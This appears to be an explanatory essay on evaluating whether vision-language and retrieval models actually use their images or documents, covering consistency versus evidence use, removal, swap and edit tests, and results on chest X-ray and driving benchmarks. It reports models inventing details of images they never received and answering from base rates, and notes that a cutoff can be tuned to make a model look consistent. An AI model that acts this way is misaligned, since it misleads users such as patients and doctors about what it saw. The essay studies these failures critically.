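Now take a test with many questions and a model that behaves like one of these four on each question. If the shares of questions are sr, s(1 − r), (1 − s)r and (1 − s)(1 − r), in the order of the table, then

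S = sr + s(1 − r) = s

R = sr + (1 − s)r = r

For example, shares of 18%, 72%, 2% and 8% give S = 0.9 and R = 0.2. A high S therefore puts no lower limit on R. In practice, the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319.

The paper singles out two broken judges: one that always returns the same verdict, which gives S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit, which gives S = 0 and R = 1. Random guessing scores close to the second judge when there are many possible answers. A model that picks at random from 100 answers changes its answer 99% of the time, so R = 0.99 and S = 0.01. Chen and colleagues therefore always report S alongside R.

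They also argue that no single score can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one, but they prove less than that. They show that a plain average gives both broken judges 0.5, so any pass mark low enough to admit one admits the other. They also show that any symmetric formula gives the two judges equal scores, but if both scores are zero, any pass mark above zero rejects both judges. The harmonic mean, 2SR/(S + R), gives both zero. So does S + R − 1, which also gives zero to random guessing with any number of answers, so the same pass mark would reject guessing too.

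A single score hides the type of failure, which a user would want to know. A model with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 has the same S + R − 1 as one with S = 0.65 and R = 0.65. The first rarely changes its answer on harmless rewordings but misses about two thirds of the changes that matter. The second catches about two thirds of the changes that matter but also gives a different answer on about a third of harmless rewordings.

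A model can have perfect scores on both measures and still be wrong. A model that answers "no" whenever there is a pneumothorax and "yes" whenever there isn't has S = 1 and R = 1, because R counts a change of answer in either direction. An evaluator still has to check some answers against an answer key.

The cutoff for answering "yes" affects both scores too. If a model gives a probability and the evaluator counts anything above 50% as "yes", small differences between wordings will sometimes move an answer across the cutoff. If the cutoff is 99%, nearly every answer is "no", so S is close to 1 and R is close to 0. A developer could therefore make a model look more consistent by raising the cutoff, without changing the model. Chen and colleagues deal with this by choosing a cutoff for each judge that gives it an S of at least 0.90, and then comparing R.

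### The same argument in terms of information

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let Q be what a question asks, W its wording, V the evidence and Y the model's answer. H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only what the question asks. It is 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and zero if the answer is certain. I(Y; V | Q) is the part of this uncertainty that disappears when they also see the evidence. For a model that always gives the same output to the same input,

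H(Y | Q) = I(Y; V | Q) + I(Y; W | Q, V)

The last term is the information the answer carries about the wording, which is zero for a perfectly consistent model. The evidence term can be zero or positive. If the model answers from the base rate, its answer depends only on Q, so all three terms are zero and the answer carries no information about the wording or the evidence.

The equation also suggests a way to tell the cases apart. If a perfectly consistent model gives different patients different answers to the same question, H(Y | Q) is above zero, and the difference can only come from the evidence. The difference may still come from the wrong part of the evidence. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model asked whether a patient has a pneumothorax could answer "yes" whenever the image shows a tube.

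Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* to explain why training may produce models that ignore images. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer, A. They prove that the best model that ignores the image scores worse in training than the best model overall by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. A model can gain less by learning to read the image when the answers are more predictable. The gain is at most 0.70 bits per question if 81% of the correct answers are "yes", and at most 0.29 bits if 95% are.

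Ahmed and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from the training score whether a model uses the image. Strictly, that holds only if the image adds nothing, because otherwise the best possible model must use it. In practice, though, the incentive to use it may be too weak to matter. Having the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across their ten types of image and question.

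### What the reliability of a test limits

Reliability sets a maximum for validity but no minimum. By the formula for the effect of random error, a test's correlation with a criterion is at most the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of 0.81 limits the correlation to 0.90. A test with that reliability could still have no correlation with the criterion, so the limit doesn't support the original inference, though it is easy to mistake for support.

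The name "true score" is misleading, because it means only the average score a test taker would get over many repetitions. A mistake that occurs every time is part of the true score, so it doesn't lower reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, likewise treats random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The reading stays at the top of the scale but reveals little about the water's temperature.

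Once a model is fairly consistent, making it more consistent also does little to raise the limit on its validity. *A standard for test reliability in group research* observes that raising reliability above 0.80 has only a limited effect on research results. At a reliability of 0.80, the limit on validity is already 0.89, so perfect reliability would raise it by only 0.11.

The formula requires a reliability coefficient, not percentage agreement. If two wordings of a question get the same answer on 90% of X-rays, the correlation between their answers is 0.80 when half of the answers to each wording are "yes", but slightly below zero when 5% are.

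Even a proper reliability coefficient depends on the test as well as the model. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for marks with no errors. In simulations that kept the model's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers differed more in quality.

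Zhu's figures also show how the limit can fail. With a reliability of 0.5223, the model's marks should correlate at most 0.72 with any criterion, but they correlated 0.92 with the error-free marks. The limit holds only if the error is unrelated to the criterion. The coefficient treats differences between the points on a checklist as random error, but both sets of marks used the same checklists and so shared these differences.

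### Objections

Inconsistency still reveals a defect. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) looks at cases where a language model answers a question correctly and then gets a paraphrase wrong. The model may well know the fact, but a user can't rely on it to give the right answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan also call sensitivity to paraphrase a genuine failure that could harm patients. An evaluator can therefore reject a model for being inconsistent.

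However, rejecting inconsistent models can raise the share of models that don't use the evidence. Suppose a hospital starts with 100 models that use the X-ray and 100 that rely on shortcuts, with the consistency rates from the earlier example. If it rejects every inconsistent model, 60 that use the X-ray and 95 that rely on shortcuts remain. The 45 rejected models had a real defect, but the chance that a randomly chosen model uses the X-ray has fallen from 50% to about 39%.

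*Base rates are legitimate information.* A good radiologist knows which conditions are rare, and this knowledge can keep an answer the same when the evidence changes. Suppose that 2% of patients have a certain disease, and that a faint shadow appears in 70% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. When the shadow is present, the probability of disease is 22%. When it is absent, the probability is 0.6%. "No" is more likely to be correct in both cases, so a model that used the evidence perfectly would give the same answer with or without the shadow.

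The model's probabilities would change, however, and a doctor might order another test at 22% but not at 0.6%. A model that used only the base rate would give 2% for every patient. If the sign were clearer, its answer would be wrong too. A base rate also applies only to a particular group of patients, so an answer based on it may be wrong at another hospital.

Some of the base rates a model learns reflect how people built the dataset and have little to do with patients. In PadChest, 81% of the answers are "yes", but in most clinics the rate would be far lower for questions such as whether a lung has collapsed. Sadanandan and Behzadan defend the 81% as clinically realistic because most questions about specific findings in curated datasets have the answer "yes", but this reason applies to curated datasets rather than to the questions doctors ask in clinics.

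Some questions can be answered without the evidence. "Does pneumonia affect the lungs?" has the same answer whichever X-ray accompanies it, so ignoring the X-ray is not an error. Such questions can't show whether a model uses the evidence, and an evaluator should leave them out. A question is suitable if its correct answer would differ between two possible X-rays.

Discarding the questions that a model can answer without the image is less reliable. A model that guesses will be right on about half of balanced yes/no questions, including many that can't be answered properly without the image. The prompt also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when told that there was no image and asked to guess than when given the same questions with no mention of the missing image. A filter that asks models to guess would therefore keep some questions that they can answer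 from the text.

*Consistency may not even be necessary.* This objection challenges the first premise, that a model that reads the X-ray gives the same answer to every wording. On a borderline X-ray, a model might put the probability of a pneumothorax at 51% under one wording and 49% under another. Its assessment has hardly changed, but a test that allows only "yes" or "no" records a flip. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's PadChest results, the model was less certain when its answers depended on the image and varied with the wording than when they were stable and didn't depend on the image, so some of those flips may be close calls. Comparing the probabilities would separate close calls from real reversals.

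Rewording a sentence can also add information. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad sentences with filler meant to preserve their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which indicate how strong the evidence is. For 67% of the first batch of 46 sentences, most annotators judged that the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. A filter that blocked a fixed list of such phrases reduced this to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes a claim. One thought so for 32 of 46 sentences, while the other two almost never thought so.

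Doctors' questions can also carry information. "Is there still a pneumothorax?" has the same correct answer as "Is there a pneumothorax?" for every X-ray, so the pair passes the strict rule of PSF-Med. But "still" implies that the patient had one before. Suppose a faint line on the X-ray is four times as likely to appear when there is a pneumothorax as when there isn't. If the prior probability of a pneumothorax is 5%, the line raises it to 17%. If "still" puts the prior at 50%, the line raises it to 80%. A careful reader would then answer "no" to the question without "still" and "yes" to the question with it, while reading the X-ray correctly both times.

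This excuse works only when the evidence is weak. If the X-ray shows a sign that is a thousand times as likely with a pneumothorax as without one, the two probabilities are 98% and 99.9%, and both answers should be "yes". An evaluator could have several radiologists read each X-ray and require the same answer to every wording only for the X-rays on which they all agree.

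## Testing whether an answer depends on the evidence

Rewording a question doesn't change the evidence. To test whether an answer depends on the evidence, an evaluator has to keep the exact wording of the question and change the image or document instead. The evaluator can remove it, replace it with a blank or with one from another case, or edit only the detail that decides the answer.

In a *removal test*, the evaluator asks a question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" with the X-ray and again without it. The reply without the X-ray is the *text-only answer*. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan classify an answer as not reliant on the image if the two replies match. Reliance on the image is one of the two criteria in their four-way classification. In a *swap test*, the evaluator shows the model another patient's X-ray and checks whether the answer changes.

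A model that reads every X-ray perfectly would normally score below 100% on both tests, so neither result is a percentage of image use with 100% as the ideal.

### What a perfect reader would score

Suppose a model uses the X-ray to answer every question correctly, but always answers "yes" when the X-ray is removed. Removing the X-ray then changes its answer only when the true answer is "no", so the removal test misses the model's use of the image on every item where the true answer is "yes". Those items make up 50% of a balanced set and 81% of Sadanandan and Behzadan's PadChest questions.

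A perfect reader changes its text-only answer exactly when that answer is wrong. The share of answers that should change is therefore the text-only error rate, which an evaluator can calculate from the answer key. This holds for any number of answer options.

In a swap test, a perfect reader changes its answer only if the two X-rays have different true answers. Let π be the share of "yes". The chance that the original X-ray is a "yes" and the replacement a "no" is π(1 − π), and the reverse is equally likely, so the share of answers that should change is

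2π(1 − π)

The table shows how many answers a perfect reader would change on three sets of questions.

| True answers that are "yes" | Removal, text-only answer always "yes" | Removal, text-only answer always "no" | Random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 81% | 19% | 81% | 31% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 9.5% |

When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a random other patient's for PSF-Med, three models changed between 19.6% and 30.8% of their answers. A model that read every X-ray correctly would change 50% of its answers on a balanced set, well above all three rates, but only 30.8% on a set where 81% of the correct answers were "yes".

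The swap formula assumes that every question has the same share of "yes" answers. Suppose half the questions ask about a finding that is present in 5% of X-rays, and half about one that is present in 95%. Half of the true answers are "yes", but a perfect reader changes only 9.5% of its answers when the X-rays are swapped, because two X-rays rarely differ on either finding.

The formula also assumes that the replacements come from the same pool as the originals. Datasets often include a question about a finding because the X-ray shows it. If 81% of the original answers are "yes" but only 10% of other patients have the finding, a perfect reader changes about 75% of its answers (0.81 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.10). An evaluator with labels for every X-ray can avoid both assumptions by counting how many swaps change the true answer.

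A model can also reach the reference point without reading the X-rays. On 100 questions with 81 "yes" answers, a perfect reader whose text-only answer is always "yes" changes 19 answers when it sees the images. A model that answers "no" to 19 X-rays at random also changes 19, but about 15 of those changes are mistakes, so its accuracy is only about 69%. Computing the change rate separately for right and wrong text-only answers distinguishes the two models. A perfect reader changes all of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, a gap of 100 percentage points. The gap is zero for a model that ignores the image and about zero for one that changes answers at random.

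An unchanged answer on a single item reveals little about whether the model used the image. If the true answer happens to match the one the model gives without an image, a perfect reader and a model that ignores images produce the same result. Both tests therefore need a reference point and are more informative over a set of questions than on any single one. A swap can be informative on a single item if the evaluator picks a replacement image with a different true answer, because a perfect reader would then always change its answer.

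### What models answer without an image

Models often answer questions about an image they were not given as if they had seen it, so the text-only answer is not a neutral baseline. Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes a missing image without expressing doubt. For their March 2026 study, they sent frontier models 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" without any image. They used GPT-5 to classify each reply as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

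The models, all from 2025, invented an image more than 60% of the time on average. Most did so 90% to 100% of the time after the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the text of a Texas number plate and put the number of people in a crowd at exactly 98. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

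Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The prompt stated that one image was attached, which imitates an undetected upload failure. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than it reported normal results. If the same bias toward disease affects yes/no questions, text-only answers will tend to be "yes", and a removal test will fail to detect image use mainly for patients who are ill.

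Without images, four of these models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the six benchmarks and was near the top of that range on the medical ones. This share depends on the questions as much as on the models. If 81% of a set's answers are "yes", a model that answers every question correctly with the image and always answers "yes" without it would keep 81% of its accuracy.

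The researchers also report that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. This is inconsistent with their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro. The model answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions correctly without images (32%) and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of nearly 37 points. On 2,000 expert medical questions, it scored 37.9% without images and gained nearly 40 points with them. The counts come from a later step of the study, so a separate run may explain the mismatch.

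Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark. The model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, is far smaller than a frontier model, yet it beat radiologists on the benchmark. Other models may not use the same cues in the text, but a high score on ReXVQA is weak evidence that a model reads X-rays.

The lower scores under an instruction to guess come from a single model, GPT-5.1. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested, and in 23 of the 30 subjects in one of them, MMMU-Pro. The researchers infer that a model that behaves as if it had an image can exploit patterns it doesn't use when it guesses openly. But the instruction also asked the model to give its reasons, so the wording may have caused part of the drop.

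The result of a removal test, which checks whether a model's answer changes when the image is taken away, can depend on how the question is worded. In *Mirage Probes*, lightly rewording a question sometimes changed the result for the same image. The model gave the same answer with and without the image under one wording, but replied that it needed the image under another.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Lucky guesses by three models would alone remove 49% of questions with five options.

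Every text-only answer to the remaining questions is wrong, so a perfect reader would change all of its answers when given the images. On the 240 remaining microscopy questions, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with the images, while random guessing would score 20%. These scores suggest that the models read the images poorly, but the questions may also be unusually hard, and errors in the answer key tend to be concentrated among them.

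### A blank image is not a missing image

For the "text-only" test in PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a uniform grey image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, they left the image out altogether. These two methods can give opposite results.

The clearest example is *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (2026), in which de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues tested whether models that choose actions in simulated driving use the picture of the road. For each of 144 frames, they kept the prompt the same and varied only the image. They gave a model the true frame, the same frame again, a plain grey image, random pixels, another frame from the same scenario, a frame from another scenario, a mirrored frame or no image.

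SmolVLM, a small model, chose the same action on 90% of the frames when grey replaced the road, which would suggest that it ignores the image. With no image at all, it chose the same action on only 10%, which would suggest that it depends on the image almost completely. The researchers conclude that the presence of an image affects this model's choice of action far more than what the image contains.

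For three larger models, the table shows how often the action stayed the same as for the true frame.

| Model | Same frame again | Grey image | No image | Frame from another scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21% | 23% | 17% | 21% |

MiniCPM-V-4.5 output "slow" on 142 of the 144 true frames, and "stop" whenever it received a grey image, random pixels or no image. Its action depends on whether the image shows a road, but hardly on what is on the road. Swapping the frame for one from another scenario reveals this. A removal test alone would suggest that the model always uses the image, because its action changed on every frame when the image was removed.

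A removal test makes the opposite error with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The model chose "stop" every time it had no view of the road, and it also chose "stop" on 57 of the true frames, which accounts for the 40%. The test would classify those 57 decisions as independent of the image. Yet the vehicle ahead was typically 5 metres away on those frames, compared with 27 metres when the model chose "slow" and 33 metres when it chose "left", so the model was probably using the image on many of them.

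A blank image can also bias a model towards one answer. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) gave a model an all-black image and asked whether the image supported a sentence. The model described details that weren't there, such as a man washing dishes indoors, and tended to answer that the image supported the sentence.

The prompt matters here too. In a separate test, SmolVLM changed its action on 11% of blank images with its standard prompt and on 53% with a minimal prompt.

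Evaluators also have to decide how to count a refusal. For one model in the driving study, the software could not read 54 of 144 replies to blank frames, compared with one reply to a true frame. Those unreadable replies accounted for the whole apparent effect of the blank frames, and the actions the software could read did not change. But the best reply a model can give to a blank image is to say that it is blank. Sadanandan and Behzadan's removal test does not allow that reply, because it compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

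Ahmed and colleagues pair each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image of a different kind. A model fails if it answers as though the black or wrong image showed what the question asks about. Before any extra training, the models failed on 45% to 88% of these inputs.

Responses are hardest to score when the original image is replaced with a wrong one of the same kind. Two people who checked the judgments disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images. If a question about a particular invoice is paired with a photograph of a street, the correct response is to point out the mismatch. But "Is there a pneumothorax?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, and nothing in the input shows that the image belongs to another patient, so the correct response is to answer for the new patient.

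### Asking about the same image twice

Kimi-K3 changed its action on 79% of frames when it received the identical image again, close to the 80% expected from a model that picks one of the five actions at random. It changed its action on 77% of frames when grey replaced the road, so that result is not evidence that its answers depended on the image.

De Curtò and colleagues therefore subtract the changes on identical images from the changes on blank ones. The difference is 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and −2 for Kimi-K3. They ran the comparison twice and reached the same conclusion about each model both times.

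The researchers classify Kimi-K3 as random with respect to the image, which goes slightly too far. A model can choose at random and still choose "stop" more often when there is an obstacle, and Kimi-K3's mix of actions differed between image conditions (p < 0.0001). The repeats show that one changed answer from this model means very little. The researchers don't claim that the model is inherently random, since the settings that made its replies readable may also have caused the randomness.

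### Hiding part of the image

A model that needs the image should do worse when most of it is hidden. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing without Looking* using POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture. Seven models scored 94% to 98% with the full picture and 50% to 57% without it, so they did need it. But they still scored 76% to 81% with three quarters of the picture blacked out. The researchers conclude that current models rely on images in a shallow way and that general clues from the scene often suffice.

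The accuracy figures alone don't establish that. Suppose half the true answers are "yes" and a perfect reader answers "no" whenever it can't see the object. It gets every "no" question right and misses only the objects that the black area hides completely. If h is the share of objects hidden in this way, then

accuracy = 1 − h/2

A perfect reader would therefore score 80% if the black area completely hid 40% of the objects. That figure is plausible, because large objects often stick out from behind a mask and some pictures contain several objects of the same kind. Without a count of the hidden objects, nobody can tell whether the models did suspiciously well.

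Lan and colleagues also dropped image tokens, the pieces in which the encoder passes a picture to the language model. Dropping 75% of them at random lowered the accuracy of two of the smaller models by only about 3%. The researchers point out that the encoder mixes information from different parts of the picture before the tokens are dropped, so the remaining tokens may still carry some information from the dropped ones.

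After the researchers added "unknown" as a possible answer, six of the seven models never chose it when the image was missing. Two of those six, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, chose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise. So a model that flags badly damaged images can still fail to flag a missing one.

### Editing the decisive detail

The most direct test changes only the detail that decides the answer. Lan and colleagues took POPE pictures that contained the object named in the question and altered that object in three ways. The table shows how often the models still answered that the object was there, as a range across models.

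| Picture | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 93–99% |
| Object's exact outline blacked out | 67–94% |
| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced by something unrelated | 27–63% |

A perfect reader would score 0% in the last row if the editing software replaced the object successfully and the picture didn't contain another one. The models score well above 0%. The two rows before the last are harder to interpret, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove at the end of a player's arm is good evidence of a glove, and "yes" may be a sensible answer. Replacing the object is therefore a fairer test than covering it.

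Lan and colleagues also compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The lead of "yes" over "no" shrank after each kind of edit, including in many cases where the answer stayed the same. A test that records only answers therefore misses some of the image's influence. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge this by describing their removal test as an upper bound on reliance on text.

An edit can also show which part of the evidence a model uses. Mirroring the road across its lanes keeps the distances the same but should change every "left" answer to "right". Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which responded sensibly to distance, chose "left" on 50 frames but never chose "right" under any condition, even when those frames were mirrored, so its answers depended on the image but not on which side was clear.

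Such a failure could also mean that the pictures lacked the necessary detail. To rule this out, de Curtò and colleagues wrote a conventional program that used only the image. It measured the distance to the vehicle ahead to within 9 centimetres on average, and its choices of left and right swapped correctly every time.

### Removing and altering documents

All of these tests also work on text. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on retrieved passages, software tool outputs and user suggestions, each of which pointed to a particular answer. They counted a piece of information as influential if the model gave that answer with the information present and at most once in four tries without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times in four tries without it, and they excluded the cases in between.

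The four tries guard against random variation. Suppose a model gives the same answer 90% of the time, with or without the information. Comparing one reply given with the information to one given without it would wrongly count the information as influential 9% of the time. Using four tries lowers this error rate to 0.3%. They help less when the model is unsure. If it gives the answer half the time, the error rate falls only from 25% to 16%.

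Asking a model what it relied on is a poor substitute. Nine of the eleven frontier models in the study credited a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Zhou and colleagues caution that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, so "not influential" in their test means only that they measured no change.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, combined removal, swapping and editing in a small study of a system that looks up three passages and answers from them. The model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, was right 83.7% of the time with no passages and 77.6% with the passages that the system retrieved. Going by accuracy alone, the passages seem useless. But with irrelevant passages it declined to answer every single time, because its instructions were to answer only from the passages. It depended on them completely, even for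 facts it already knew. (The runs without passages had to use a different instruction, so the comparison is not exact.)

Fasolino then tried to make the passages false by replacing a name or number or inserting a negation. Many edits failed because the passage contained nothing suitable to change. Changing a number in all three passages worked in only 6% of cases. An evaluator who didn't check whether the edits had worked could have wrongly concluded that the model ignored its evidence. An earlier version of the study had the opposite problem, because a programming error altered one passage in every control, where all the passages should have been left unchanged.

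Counting only the edits that took effect, the model lost 0.4% of its previously correct answers with no altered passages, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three. These losses are a good sign that the model uses its evidence, though Fasolino treats them as a security weakness, which they also are if an attacker can alter the passages. But a lost answer doesn't always mean that the model followed the edit. With three altered passages, only 15% of the replies contained the inserted falsehood, and in 63% the model declined to commit to an answer. The percentages are also rough, because the study had just 37 different questions.

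These questions were about famous people and places, and the model could often answer them from memory. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) avoids this problem by making two copies of a passage that differ in one fact, such as a name or date, and using a different invented value in each. The question stays the same, but the correct answer changes, and the evaluator knows both answers in advance. A model that relies on memory or on typical answers has almost no chance of getting both right.

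Editing a document can also remove the answer. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives the example of a museum's founder whose birthplace appears in a single sentence. If the evaluator deletes that sentence, the model should stop naming the town. The study tested a trained research agent on edited evidence. The agent responded correctly to 92% of the paraphrases, which should not change its answer, but to only 69% of the edits that should change it.

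## Chest X-ray models that are stable without the image

In PSF-Med and *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan asked models questions about chest X-rays in several wordings, then asked again with the X-ray blanked out or missing. They conclude that the models with the most consistent answers tend to use the image least. Their results show that a model can be consistent while ignoring the image, but the evidence for a general trade-off between consistency and image use is much weaker.

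### Flip rates in PSF-Med

PSF-Med contains 26,850 questions about X-rays from the United States (MIMIC-CXR), Spain (PadChest) and Vietnam (VinDr-CXR). About 81% of them ask whether a finding is present. The nine models tested had flip rates from 3% to 37%. SAIL Lab (2026), the two researchers' group at the University of New Haven, also publishes a leaderboard for the 12,791 yes/no questions, with these per-paraphrase flip rates.

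| Model | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 6.4% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| CheXone | 8.2% | 12.0% | 11.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 8.3% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 7.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 15.6% | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| RadFM | 13.7% | 32.8% | 54.7% |

The lab leaves the two results of 0.8%, which appear to be the best, out of the model's average. In both cases the model answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions, so the lab treats it as having collapsed onto one answer. RadFM's 54.7% on VinDr-CXR is too high to be explained by random answering. Two random answers to a yes/no question differ at most half the time, so the wording must be systematically affecting RadFM's answers.

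LLaVA-Rad's 0.8% on the leaderboard is hard to reconcile with an earlier result. In the February 2026 version of PSF-Med, which covered six models, LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on 58.2% of the PadChest questions, more than any other model. That figure is the share of questions with at least one changed answer, while the leaderboard reports the share of question-paraphrase pairs, but this difference is too small to explain the gap. The leaderboard has about 4.3 pairs per PadChest question, so if 0.8% of pairs changed, at most 3.4% of questions could have a changed answer. The questions, the prompt or the way the software read the replies must also differ.

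Different models rarely flipped on the same questions. In the February version, the correlation between two models' flips averaged only 0.07. Faulty rewordings would tend to make models flip on the same questions, so the low correlation is some evidence that most flips come from the models rather than from faulty rewordings.

### Two sizes of MedGemma

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma with CheXagent on 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present. They asked each question with the correct X-ray, with a blank image and with another patient's X-ray chosen at random. They measured accuracy on 1,842 questions with verified labels.

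| Model | Flips | Unchanged with blank image | Changed after swap | Flips with blank image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% | 15.2% | 74.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 71.2% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% | 29.3% | 68.4% |

The larger MedGemma flips half as often as the smaller one, and its answers depend less on which image it gets. Sadanandan and Behzadan infer that some of the larger model's consistency may come from stable guesses based on the text. CheXagent doesn't fit this pattern, because it flips most often of the three models, yet more of its answers stay the same when the image is blank than MedGemma-4B's do.

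The 85.0% of answers that stayed the same should also be compared with what a perfect reader of X-rays would do. Given the same text-only answers, a perfect reader would keep the correct ones and change the rest, so the share kept would equal the model's text-only accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report that accuracy here, but it must lie between about 60% and 90%, because MedGemma-27B was right on 74.8% of questions with the X-ray and changed 15% of its answers without it. The 85% could therefore be too high or about right.

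The researchers also suggest that if a model's consistency comes from analysing the image, its flip rate should rise when the image is removed. By this test, the X-ray does make MedGemma-27B's answers more consistent, since its flip rate rises from 9.4% to 15.2% with a blank image. MedGemma-4B's flip rate rises much more, while CheXagent's barely changes.

Even the order of the two MedGemma models is uncertain. In PSF-Med's main results for MIMIC-CXR, the 27B version flips on 10.6% of pairs and the 4B version on 6.7%. The leaderboard reverses the order, with 6.4% for the 27B version and 8.3% for the 4B version. If the main results are right, the smaller model is both more consistent and more responsive to the image, so there is no trade-off between the two properties here.

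### What the attention maps show

PSF-Med also examines where a model attends. Attention weights are numbers that control how much each part of the input contributes to the model's processing of each token. Radiologists have drawn boxes around the findings in some PadChest X-rays, so Sadanandan and Behzadan could check whether the weights were high inside the boxes. For 200 X-rays, they averaged MedGemma-4B's weights over its middle layers and marked the tenth of the image with the highest values.

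The marked area covered an average of 14.2% of the radiologist's box when the model kept its answer under rewording, and 8.4% when the answer flipped. The share of the marked area that fell inside the box was 29.0% for stable answers and 10.6% for flips.

Stable answers were associated with more attention to the radiological finding, which is evidence against a trade-off between consistency and image use. Sadanandan and Behzadan present this result as confirming the trade-off, but they also write that flips correlate with failures of visual grounding, meaning failures to base the answer on the image.

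The result is weak, because a randomly placed area covering a tenth of the image would cover a tenth of any box on average. That makes 14.2% only slightly better than chance and 8.4% slightly worse. The boxes probably also differed in size. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives the size of the box relative to the marked area, which works out at roughly 20% of the image for stable answers and 13% for flips. These are estimates because the published figures are averages. A large finding, such as an enlarged heart, is easier to see and easier for the marked area to hit, so its size could explain both the stable answers and the attention to the box.

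The researchers also caution that attention weights don't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that 200 X-rays are too few to generalise from.

### Four classes of answer

*Consistent but Dangerous* applies both kinds of test to each item, which is one question about one X-ray. An item is consistent if it passes the all-paraphrases criterion. It is "changed" if the answer to the original question differs from the text-only answer, and "unchanged" if the two match. Sadanandan and Behzadan label the four combinations as follows.

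| | Changed without the X-ray | Unchanged without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Inconsistent | Fragile | Worst |

The researchers tested the original MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, along with versions they had fine-tuned to reduce flips. One fine-tuned version of MedGemma has new trainable weights in 5 of the model's 34 layers, and another has them in all 34. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the MIMIC-CXR questions and 81% of the PadChest questions.

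| Model | Dataset | Items | Any-flip rate | Consistent, changed | Inconsistent, changed | Consistent, unchanged | Inconsistent, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | MIMIC-CXR | 98 | 42.9% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| MedGemma | PadChest | 861 | 81.7% | 9.3% | 47.9% | 9.1% | 33.8% |
| MedGemma, 5 layers tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 98 | 20.4% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| MedGemma, 5 layers tuned | PadChest | 861 | 43.6% | 2.7% | 25.6% | 53.8% | 18.0% |
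| MedGemma, 34 layers tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 98 | 4.1% | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% |
| MedGemma, 34 layers tuned | PadChest | 861 | 23.8% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad | MIMIC-CXR | 78 | 30.8% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | PadChest | 732 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 78 | 21.8% | 21.8% | 10.3% | 56.4% | 11.5% |
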